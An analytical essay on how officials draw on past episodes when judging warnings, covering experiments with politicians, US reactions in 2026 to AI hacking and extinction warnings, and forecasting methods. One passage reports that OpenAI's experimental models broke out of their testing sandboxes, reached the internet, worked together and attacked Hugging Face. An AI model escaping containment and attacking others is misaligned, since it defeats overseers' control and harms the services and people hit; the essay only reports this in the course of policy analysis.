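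In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, explained to *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia far too much and that Putin had other options. He did not blame Iraq, though that would have been easier because it would have moved the fault to Washington. His explanation is more credible than most because he was admitting a misjudgement by his own side. The French were largely right about the cost of the invasion, but wrong to assume that Putin saw it too.

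Any of three more recent episodes could have led an official in Paris or Berlin to doubt the warnings of a Russian invasion, even if that official never thought of Iraq. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. In August 2021 American officials had misjudged how quickly the Afghan government would fall. Press reports in February 2022 gave the 16th as the likely day of the invasion, but Russia did not invade that day.

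Anyone who did think of Iraq should have asked which features of that case also applied to the warning about Ukraine. In 2003 the claim concerned hidden weapons, and the governments making it wanted a war. In 2022 commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops, and the Americans had much less reason to exaggerate because they had said that they would not fight in Ukraine. Putin's intention remained uncertain, and the old errors were a fair reason to ask for evidence of it.

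The memory of Iraq probably had its clearest effect on the people giving the warnings. American and British officials published intelligence unusually quickly and in detail, and Blinken told the Security Council that he would be glad to be proved wrong. They had learned that their word alone would not be enough. Studies of precedents can easily miss this effect because most look at the people who receive warnings.

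### Experiments on serving politicians

Case histories cannot show what an official would have done if they had remembered the past differently, but experiments can compare officials who receive different information. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Two of them explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* that they did this face to face, which makes it unlikely that assistants filled in the answers.

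*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports how 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens responded to a well-known puzzle about a disease. In the usual version, the disease will kill 600 people if nothing is done, and participants choose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of them and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Other participants read the same two options described as deaths. When the options described lives saved, 41 per cent of the politicians and 36 per cent of the citizens took the gamble. When they described deaths, 80 per cent of the politicians and 71 per cent of the citizens did.

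Sheffer and colleagues gave politicians two versions of a problem about an invented disease. The arithmetic was the same in both, but the change of wording shifted the politicians' answers by 39 points, so officials evidently do not bring fixed positions to every problem. A precedent may work in a similar way, since a minister who thinks of the pandemic will probably think about deaths, and one who thinks of the early internet will probably think about lost growth. The study did not test the effect of precedents, though, and its invented disease was not associated with any political party.

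Sheffer and colleagues also stress that politicians are more prone than citizens to throw good money after bad, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A further 382 politicians read about a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and fallen short of its expected return by either $50 million or $200 million. When the department asked for another $100 million, 84 per cent of the politicians voted to continue, against 71 per cent of the citizens. But politicians who read about the larger loss were slightly less likely to continue than those who read about the smaller one (81 per cent against 86), though the difference may be due to chance. The department had also forecast that the extension would recover all the money, and anyone who believed that had a good reason to vote for it.

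Some of the politicians also read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Support was 81 per cent among them and 86 per cent among the others, a difference that may again be due to chance. This is slight evidence against the idea that electoral interest determines such decisions, though an imaginary election is a weak test of how politicians respond to a real one.

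The politicians were also more attached than the citizens to whichever policy was described as the existing one. This matters because acting on most warnings means departing from current policy. An official who cites the year 2000 bug when doing nothing about an AI warning may simply prefer to leave things alone and be using the bug as a convenient justification.

### Whether officials respond as other people do

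Most experiments on historical analogies used students or members of the public, so it matters whether officials react in the same way. In a 2022 paper, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from 26 studies that gave the same experiment to political elites and ordinary people. The effects differed significantly in 39 comparisons, and in 19 (about 12 per cent) after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer concluded that the gap between elites and the public is smaller than political scientists tend to assume.

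Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks but meant less than it seemed to. They removed 23 comparisons that were placebos, were not political or only checked whether participants had noticed the treatment, and they combined similar ones. Only 28 of the remaining treatments significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected the elites. If a treatment affects neither group, both will respond to it alike, and comparing them cannot show how they differ.

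Among the 30 treatments that moved elites, 63 per cent had a significantly different effect on the public. That figure is probably too high, because selecting treatments with significant effects in one group favours those where chance exaggerated the effect, which widens the gap with the other group. The true share is probably between 12 and 63 per cent, which leaves the question open. Guntermann and Lenz also cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

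Elites and the public agreed more closely when they received no treatment. Across the studies, their decisions and attitudes had a correlation of 0.87. Results from the public are therefore a fair first guess at how officials will judge a situation, but a much less certain guide to how new information will change officials' minds.

### The missing experiment on AI warnings

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave officials the same AI warning with different precedents. Such an experiment could begin by asking legislators about their party and their views on regulating technology. Each legislator would then read the laboratory's warning about water utilities, preceded by a paragraph on the year 2000 bug, on the pandemic or on neither, and would estimate the danger and say whether to delay the model. If officials use precedents only to express positions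 they already hold, the paragraph should make no difference, and the legislators' earlier answers should predict their responses. Another group would decide first and choose a precedent afterwards. If their choices closely followed their decisions, that would show how easily people find a past episode to support a decision.

Recruiting enough legislators would be difficult. The overall effect in the studies of Versailles and Munich was 0.08 of a standard deviation, and an experiment needs about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting the effect of 0.24 found among less informed people would take about 270 per group. The United States has fewer than 7,500 state legislators, and one recent survey of their views on AI drew on 129 of them. A study of officials could therefore detect the larger effect with great effort, but not the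 smaller one, and a null result from a hundred legislators would be almost uninformative.

### How far precedents cause judgements

When officials and their party already have settled positions, the evidence favours Mumford. The sides in the Iraq debate would have disagreed without Munich or Vietnam, and the analogies gave each side little more than a slogan. Precedents seem to have more influence on how officials carry out a policy. The memory of Korea limited Johnson's war, and the memory of Iraq changed how Blinken presented his evidence but did not make him doubt it.

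Ideology can also shape sincere reasoning. Mumford suggests that after 2001 the Bush administration's worldview guided its members' choice of analogies. People reasoning this way recall the episodes that fit their outlook, find them convincing and grow more certain. Under Levy's definition, greater confidence is a form of learning, so the precedent has had an effect even though nobody changed sides.

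Precedents should have the most effect on officials who have no settled view, and many still have none on advanced AI. But these officials often get their precedents from someone who already has a view. Mumford quotes the journalist James Fallows, who observed in 2002 that comparisons with Munich made doubters in Washington look weak, whatever the speakers believed. An adviser who dislikes regulation may mention the year 2000 bug purely because it helps his case. A junior minister who has never thought about AI may then sincerely conclude that such warnings are usually exaggerated, and repeat the comparison to her colleagues as a lesson of history.

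## How US officials received the AI warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 were a rough substitute for the missing experiment. Within six months, US officials received several prominent AI warnings that differed in the harm they described, their evidence and the response they called for. Reporters recorded what many officials said and did. Quotations show what officials were willing to tell reporters, but they are much weaker evidence of why officials held those views.

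### A hacking model in April

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at attacking software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own systems. Commentators soon compared it to GPT-2. Marcus complained of another round of hype. The Decoder recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, but pointed out that this time Anthropic had evidence, since an AI had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

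Officials reacted quickly. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

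Vice President JD Vance had championed deregulating AI. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that he became more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reported that, on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies that month, he said such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope with the attacks. His fear resembled the invented laboratory's warning about water utilities.

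On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, although the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

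No official in these accounts mentions GPT-2 or any other past alarm, though some may have thought of one privately. Khong's theory suggests why they might not have needed one. Officials use precedents to answer questions that a warning leaves open, and this warning left fewer open than most. It came with a list of flaws, and officials could easily contact the people able to repair them.

### From a drug-approval model to export controls

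A precedent did come up once officials discussed a lasting response. By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported Hassett's statement on 6 May that future models might reach the public only after developers had "proven [them] safe, just like an FDA drug". Hassett had already accepted that the danger was real, and he was using the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines as a model for the response.

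This would have been a sharp reversal. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring safety tests. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change of mind to Mythos. But the order Trump signed on 2 June was milder, and his adviser David Sacks stressed that it expressly ruled out an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, concluded that those who wanted faster AI development still had the upper hand.

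Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher measure. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the general public (Fortune, 2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic took the models down. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

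The procedure itself was old. The department relied on a 2018 export-control law, and the government had restricted exports of encryption software in a similar way for about two decades. Officials can follow a precedent like this without remembering it, because the existing law already provides a response, along with that response's weaknesses. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that this new use of the powers raised questions for the whole industry, in a letter his office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

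In late June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the arrangement an "ad hoc regulatory regime". According to DW, the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

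Whatever their reasons, these officials did not discount the danger from hacking. The licence requirement may even have been an overreaction, since it also cut off American users from the models, and Lutnick withdrew it in under three weeks.

### A resignation and a divided Congress

The next warnings were about human extinction. Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores AI code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Current employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

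Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans. Their proposals varied widely:

- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, pressed for a bill he had introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers build a "kill switch" into AI systems.
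- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of planning anything broader. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the elections.

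The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, also objected. The member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Yet the member supported the select committee because it would spare the member's own staff from having to learn about AI in depth. Rejecting a warning but backing a response to it is less familiar than accepting a warning and failing to act.

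Distrusting extreme claims is partly reasonable, because extreme events are rare and claims about them need stronger evidence than claims about ordinary events. But the member was talking about how extreme predictions affect the reputation of the person making them. An official who judged warnings on that basis, without looking at the evidence, would reject a true warning of extreme danger as readily as a false one.

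### The "hoax" and the twelve years

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down and warning about swarms of AI agents seizing the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support for more caution. Trump responded on the Monday with six posts, calling himself the "Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he said the fear of AI was wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX" (the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia) or the "Global Warming Scam". Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that Trump put his impeachments in the same category.

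A week later he turned the comparison into an argument about track records. In a post quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote that "the same people" who had said everyone would be dead in twelve years because of global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. This is a cry-wolf argument, and it contains three errors.

The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. Politicians and newspapers shortened this to "twelve years left", which turned a deadline for action into a date for the end of the world. That date is still four years away, so even the distorted version has not been tested yet. Trump was also holding one group's supposed failure against a mostly different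 group. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei are not known for climate forecasts, though some of the politicians who took up their warning, such as Sanders, have campaigned on both subjects.

In his posts, he also promised to be careful. He relied on the Justice Department to "rein things in" if necessary, and on 19 September he proposed an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" to watch over the industry using existing law. He rejected new rules and the prediction of a takeover, but he did not claim that AI was harmless.

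### Suspicion of the companies

Republican senators raised a different objection in Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, companies came to him "all the time" to ask for regulation, and what they meant was that they did not want any competition.

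Scott dealt with those companies himself, so his memory is the kind of precedent that Jervis thought most powerful. It is relevant evidence about executives' motives, but he also needed to ask how often a sincerely worried company asks for regulation. If 60 per cent of self-interested companies ask and 90 per cent of worried ones do, a request should make him slightly more inclined to believe that the company is worried, however many self-interested requests he remembers. A company can also be right about a danger and profit from the rules against it.

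Trump used history in the opposite way. He asked when anyone had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump found the request suspicious because no industry had made one like it, whereas Scott found it suspicious because companies make such requests constantly. Both claims can be true, since the companies Scott described expected to gain from the rules. But the two politicians, who belong to the same party, reached the same conclusion from opposite descriptions of the past, as one would expect if they had settled on it beforehand.

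Neither explanation fits Coxon, who gave up his shares, and not all sceptics accepted these explanations. The political communication scholar David Karpf wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the insiders meant what they said, but that their sincerity was no reason to believe them. Karpf's position is more careful than the senators' because it separates the speaker's sincerity from the truth of the claim.

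### Bill Gates in October

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates then said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". In early October, Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates' 'fearmongering' AI warning* (2026) reported senators' reactions. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the remark "incredibly irresponsible" and worried that the largest companies would use public fear to get rules that crowded out smaller ones. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worried that the Republicans who controlled Congress would let AI companies do as they liked.

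Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, noted that Gates's warning was milder than those of AI insiders who had spoken of a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. King had heard a more extreme warning only weeks before, and it made Gates sound moderate to him, although commentators usually assume that earlier warnings make an audience less receptive.

### The reactions compared

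The table lists the officials' reactions in the reports above. "None" in the third column means that the official named no past episode there.

| Month | Official and party | Precedent named | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Scott Bessent, Republican administration | None | Warned bank chiefs, with Powell |
| April | JD Vance, Republican | None | Urged AI companies to work together |
| May | Kevin Hassett, Republican administration | Approval of new medicines | Floated vetting of models before release |
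| June | Howard Lutnick, Republican administration | None | Required export licences, then lifted the requirement |
| September | Ted Lieu, Democrat | None | Promoted the "kill switch" bill |
| September | Nathaniel Moran, Republican | None | Introduced that bill with Lieu, and urged prudence |
| September | Anna Paulina Luna, Republican | None | Called for a special session |
| September | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | None | Announced a bill to pause advanced AI |
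| September | Ruben Gallego, Democrat | None | Proposed a select committee |
| September | Mike Johnson, Republican | None | Scheduled only a bill on data centres |
| September | Unnamed committee member, Democrat | Earlier visitors with extreme predictions | Supported a select committee |
| September | Donald Trump, Republican | Climate warnings, the Russia investigation, his impeachments | Rejected new rules |
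| September | Ted Cruz, Republican | None | None reported |
| September | Rick Scott, Republican | Companies that asked him for regulation | None reported |
| September | Ted Budd, Republican | None | None reported |
| October | John Cornyn, Republican | None | None reported |
| October | Angus King, independent | Earlier warnings of extinction by AI | None reported |
| October | Elizabeth Warren, Democrat | None | None reported |

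Five of these 19 people named a precedent. None of the six members of Congress who proposed a law, a committee or a special session in September did. Some may have had a precedent in mind without mentioning it, because journalists in Capitol corridors collect only a sentence or two. Still, the two who cited the past to dismiss the danger outright, Trump and the unnamed Democrat, both relied on the record of people who make alarming claims. Nobody in the table cited a past disaster as a reason to act, which is surprising given how often legislators had cited social media in earlier years.

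### What commentators remembered instead

Commentators used a much wider range of precedents. In R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden, who wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, began with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the end of the world for 2012, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". Thunberg's case resembles Trump's twelve years. In 2018 she had shared a claim that humanity was doomed unless it stopped using fossil fuels within five years, so 2023 was the deadline for stopping rather than the date of an apocalypse.

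Failed predictions of the end of the world are also a poor reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate a starting probability). Nobody would survive to record a correct one, so the record would contain only failures whether such predictions were usually foolish or often nearly right. Predictions of smaller catastrophes, such as Gates's prediction of a billion deaths, do not have this problem.

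Others compared AI with Covid-19, either to support the warnings or to dispute them. In February a commentary in RealClearWorld (2026) criticised an essayist who had compared AI with the first weeks of the pandemic, because he had not explained how AI would do harm beyond taking people's jobs. For the essayist, Covid was a danger that people noticed too late. Michael Lind (2026) used it as an example of panic, at least in his title, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. He opens by arguing that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI because it is a tool with different uses in different industries, an argument that does not depend on the comparison with Covid.

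Writers also brought up the year 2000 bug. In May, the historian Zachary Loeb argued in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that remembering the bug can help people think about AI, and noted a tendency to concentrate on the most disastrous possibilities. In November, Real Clear Wire published Kenneth Smith's *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (2026), with a summary that called on the nation to modernise safely. A *No sacred cows* column in The Spectator Australia cited other episodes, including elite panic over the printing press and television, and experts' handling of the financial crisis and the pandemic.

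None of the officials in the table cited Covid, the year 2000 bug or GPT-2, the precedents that most writers on AI policy would have expected. Their precedents overlapped on climate change, which Trump and Hyden both cited on 21 September. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Trump may have taken the idea of a manufactured panic from such allies, as Basu implies, but he had called climate change a hoax for over a decade and hardly needed anyone to suggest it.

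### Party, profit, China and the election

Precedent is one of five possible explanations for how officials responded. The strongest evidence for choosing between them comes from comparing the responses to two warnings, in April and September, that Anthropic or its staff issued. Officials in a Republican administration acted within days on the warning about hacking, while the president called the warning about extinction a hoax.

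Party predicts the September and October reactions fairly well, since most officials who called for action were Democrats and most who dismissed the danger were Republicans. It does not predict the April reactions, or those of Luna, Moran and the unnamed Democrat. Party may matter most when a warning implies new regulation, on which the parties already disagree, and less when it implies that banks should repair their software.

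Suspicion of commercial motives has the same problem. Bessent and Vance took Anthropic's claims seriously in April, even though the administration was already in dispute with the company. Anthropic also had at least as much to gain from publicity then, because it was offering a new product to selected customers. Suspicion may explain why the senators opposed rules written with the companies' help, but officials seem to set it aside when they can check a claim for themselves.

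Competition with China affects what officials do about the warnings more than whether they believe them. Budd said there was no need to slow down because China was not slowing down, and he wanted engineers to concentrate on safety. That view is consistent with accepting the danger. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, thought the United States could strengthen safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Trump treated the rivalry as a reason to doubt the warnings. In a post quoted in Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026), he wrote that the only reason for the "attack" on AI was that the United States was leading. In June, however, concern about foreigners obtaining the technology had pushed his administration the other way.

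The approaching election explains the timing of some reactions. Congress was about to leave Washington, many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, and Trump's posts defended AI together with data centres, an issue on which many voters opposed him. The election cannot easily explain why a member of Congress who spoke anonymously dismissed Coxon.

The comparison between April and September has a serious weakness. The officials who acted in April were mostly not the ones who spoke in September. Trump had shown no interest in Mythos in April and may have held the same view all along. The harms, the evidence and the requests also all changed between the two months, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference.

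Trump's climate comparison looks like a justification rather than a cause, judging by the tests for telling the two apart. He had opposed AI rules since returning to office, long before he made the comparison, and it did not hurt him with his supporters. Scott's recollection could be either a cause or a justification. The unnamed Democrat is the most likely to have learned from experience, because the member broke with most of the party and, being anonymous, could not get credit for it.

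### How the April warning has fared

Officials will probably remember Mythos when they judge Anthropic's next warning, so it matters whether the warning about Mythos was right. The evidence that the model could hack well is fairly strong. TheWrap reported that Mythos easily found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. In September China's minister of state security singled out Mythos and an OpenAI model for their hacking abilities, according to RTL Today, though his job gives him reason to stress foreign threats.

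There is less evidence about harm. The best-known attack since April was on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's experimental models broke out of their secure testing spaces, reached the internet and worked together, whereas Vance had feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants.

The Hugging Face attack makes his general fear more plausible, but it involved neither Mythos nor a local service. Anthropic's restriction may have helped prevent attacks with Mythos by giving selected organisations time to repair their systems, or the model may have been less dangerous in practice than officials feared. The year 2000 bug raises the same question, but Italy offers a comparison in that case, and there is none for Mythos. The Mythos warning should count as right about the model's abilities and unresolved about the harm.

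Anthropic's warning could easily acquire a worse reputation. Fortune wrote in June that Anthropic had deemed such models too dangerous to release, then released one two months later. Anyone who remembers only those two facts will think of GPT-2, and may forget that Fable 5 was a different model from the one Anthropic had held back and that Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners.

### What the midterm results changed

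The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender in September that AI should be among the party's top priorities in the new Congress. Any AI law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and Trump rejected new rules in September.

The election result is poor evidence that voters accepted the warnings. Data centres had become a major issue in the campaign, according to RTL Today, but voters can oppose them for their electricity use without fearing extinction. The election changed who can schedule votes, but there is no reason to think it changed officials' beliefs about AI. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who had not decided in September whether to create a select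 committee, will be able to create one. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong will probably chair a committee, because senior members of the minority party usually become chairs when their party wins a majority.

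## Methods for reducing the errors, and how well they work

Officials will go on comparing AI warnings with the past, because they have little else to go on. Most methods for reducing the errors therefore accept the comparison and make somebody check it. Richard Neustadt, who had investigated the swine flu programme, and the historian Ernest May designed the best-known check in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They thought that officials with a new problem usually jumped straight to what to do, and relied on whichever comparison somebody remembered. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes what they recommended instead:

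1. Write down which facts are known, which are unclear and which people are only presuming.
2. When somebody compares the situation with a past one, list the likenesses and the differences.
3. For each important presumption, ask what new evidence would change it.

Neustadt and May called the request for new evidence "Alexander's question", after Russell Alexander, the vaccine adviser who asked it in 1976 and got no answer. May thought people should keep discussing a comparison until they had found at least three similarities and three differences.

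### Is this warning another GPT-2?

Suppose a minister reads the government laboratory's report about the AI model and the water utilities and says, "This is another GPT-2." Her adviser sorts the facts about both cases.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | The water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Known | OpenAI held back its full text generator for nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse | In tests, the model broke into software that utilities use, and its developer plans to release it in eight weeks |
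| Unclear | Whether the delay prevented any misuse | Whether criminals could do what the laboratory's staff did, and how many utilities have the same flaws |
| Presumed | OpenAI wanted publicity | The laboratory is exaggerating too |

The minister's remark depends almost entirely on the bottom row. The adviser then lists likenesses and differences.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The warning came before the model's full release | A developer gave the first warning, and a government laboratory gave the second |
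| The remedy was delay | GPT-2 could produce misleading text, while the new model could cut off water |
| Nobody had yet suffered the harm | OpenAI was guessing at misuse, while the laboratory has shown a break-in |
| The harm depended on what other people did with the model | Utilities can use the delay to repair their software, and nobody could repair readers |

The minister can't judge the new warning by counting the entries. She expects no harm because none followed GPT-2, so she needs to know why none did. Two likely reasons are that people could already write misleading text cheaply, and that the full model was barely more convincing than the smaller versions OpenAI had already released. These reasons apply to the utilities only if criminals can break into them just as easily without the new model.

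The minister might answer Alexander's question by saying that she would change her mind if a second team, without the laboratory's specialist knowledge, used the model to take over a test copy of a utility's control system within a week. The laboratory should answer the question too. It should say in advance that it would drop its request if a model that anybody can download can already do the same, because delaying this one would then achieve little.

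Neustadt and May also advised officials to put odds on what they expected. If the minister says there will be no attack but would refuse to stake £20 to win £1 on it, she must think the chance of an attack is above about 5 per cent. That would justify the delay if an attack would do thirty times as much damage as the delay.

They also recommended drawing a timeline. A timeline of AI warnings since 2019 would include Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos, which also concerned hacking and was right about the model's abilities. The minister thought of GPT-2 because it is famous, but Mythos is the closer case.

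The evidence for the procedure is case histories. Neustadt and May's main success story was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers made few historical comparisons and examined those they made. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but one with Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to begin with a surprise air strike. Neustadt and May already knew how the crisis had ended when they praised how Kennedy's team handled it. The scrutiny also did not produce agreement, since Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who took part, thought the Pearl Harbor comparison was false.

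Donato suggests that listing the differences between Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009 might have shown why tactics that worked in one country would fail in the other. That may be so, but the differences that mattered are easier to pick out now. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some officials used the procedure and others did not.

### Several cases instead of one

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more systematic way of using past cases. They asked experts to list past cases similar to a new conflict, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the experts, then worked out a forecast from these answers.

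Across eight conflicts, experts' unaided forecasts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while their forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though these experts may have known more to begin with. Working together did not improve accuracy. With only eight conflicts and a few dozen experts, the true benefit could be quite different from the 14 points measured, and most forecasts were wrong even with the method.

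A minister can't get the same benefit by listening to the most confident adviser. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary by the operations research association INFORMS, reports that experts in a related study were right in 28 per cent of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41 per cent of the 35 they made with low confidence. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasts more.

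Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared using a few familiar cases with using a larger set. The larger set worked better in their first test, which covered investment decisions in private equity, the business of buying companies to sell them at a profit. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise, in which staff traced an investment's expected path step by step and forecast a median return of about 50 per cent. They then filled in a table of similar investments and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest ones. Some investments do beat similar ones by that much, but the staff needed a reason to expect it.

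In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenues by weighting each past film by its similarity to the new one. These forecasts were better than those from regression, a standard statistical method. The head of one large studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he usually compared a new film with only one earlier film and had never used more than two.

An adviser could treat past warnings the same way, by adding up the similarity scores of the cases where the warning proved right and dividing by the total of all the scores. The scores in this example are invented.

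| Past warning | Similarity (out of 10) | Did the technical claim hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Old business software would misread the year 2000 | 6 | Yes |
| Chips in lifts and other devices would fail in 2000 | 5 | No |
| The full GPT-2 was much riskier than the smaller versions | 2 | No |
| Mythos could break into widely used software | 9 | Yes |

The result is 15 divided by 22, or about 68 per cent. A minister who thought only of GPT-2 would have put the chance at zero. But the method works for films because every film has a known revenue. If the adviser instead asks whether serious harm would have followed each warning, the answer is disputed for the old software and not yet known for Mythos, and no choice of weights can make up for those missing outcomes.

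Collecting more cases can be quick. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgency wars, with their strategies and outcomes, in just over 36 hours. McKinsey Quarterly reports that he and his colleagues used the list in decisions about strategy in Iraq.

### Reference classes and forecasting training

Sepp's list was a reference class, from which a forecaster could take a starting probability. The best evidence that people can learn to use reference classes comes from forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won by training its volunteers, putting them in teams, picking out the best and combining their estimates.

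The project also randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took no more than an hour and taught them, among other things, to start from comparable cases and then adjust for new evidence. Each year, volunteers could choose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not.

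Trained volunteers scored between 6 and 12 per cent better than untrained ones in all four years, a modest gain but a good one for an hour's training. Forecasts that volunteers explained using comparison classes also tended to be more accurate. This evidence is weaker, because volunteers chose when to use such classes and may have done so on the questions that suited them. The volunteers were also unusual people. Two thirds had some graduate education, and the untrained group spent about four hours a week on forecasting.

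For many tournament questions, forecasters could find a set of comparable cases that few people would dispute. Even for a new railway, planners must decide whether to count trams and underground lines as comparable, and their choice affects the forecast. With AI, people who disagree about the danger also disagree about which cases to count.

Suppose researchers at an AI company warn that their next model could cause a catastrophe. A sceptic puts the warning in the class of "failed doomsday predictions". A supporter puts it among warnings from a technology's own builders. The supporter lists five:

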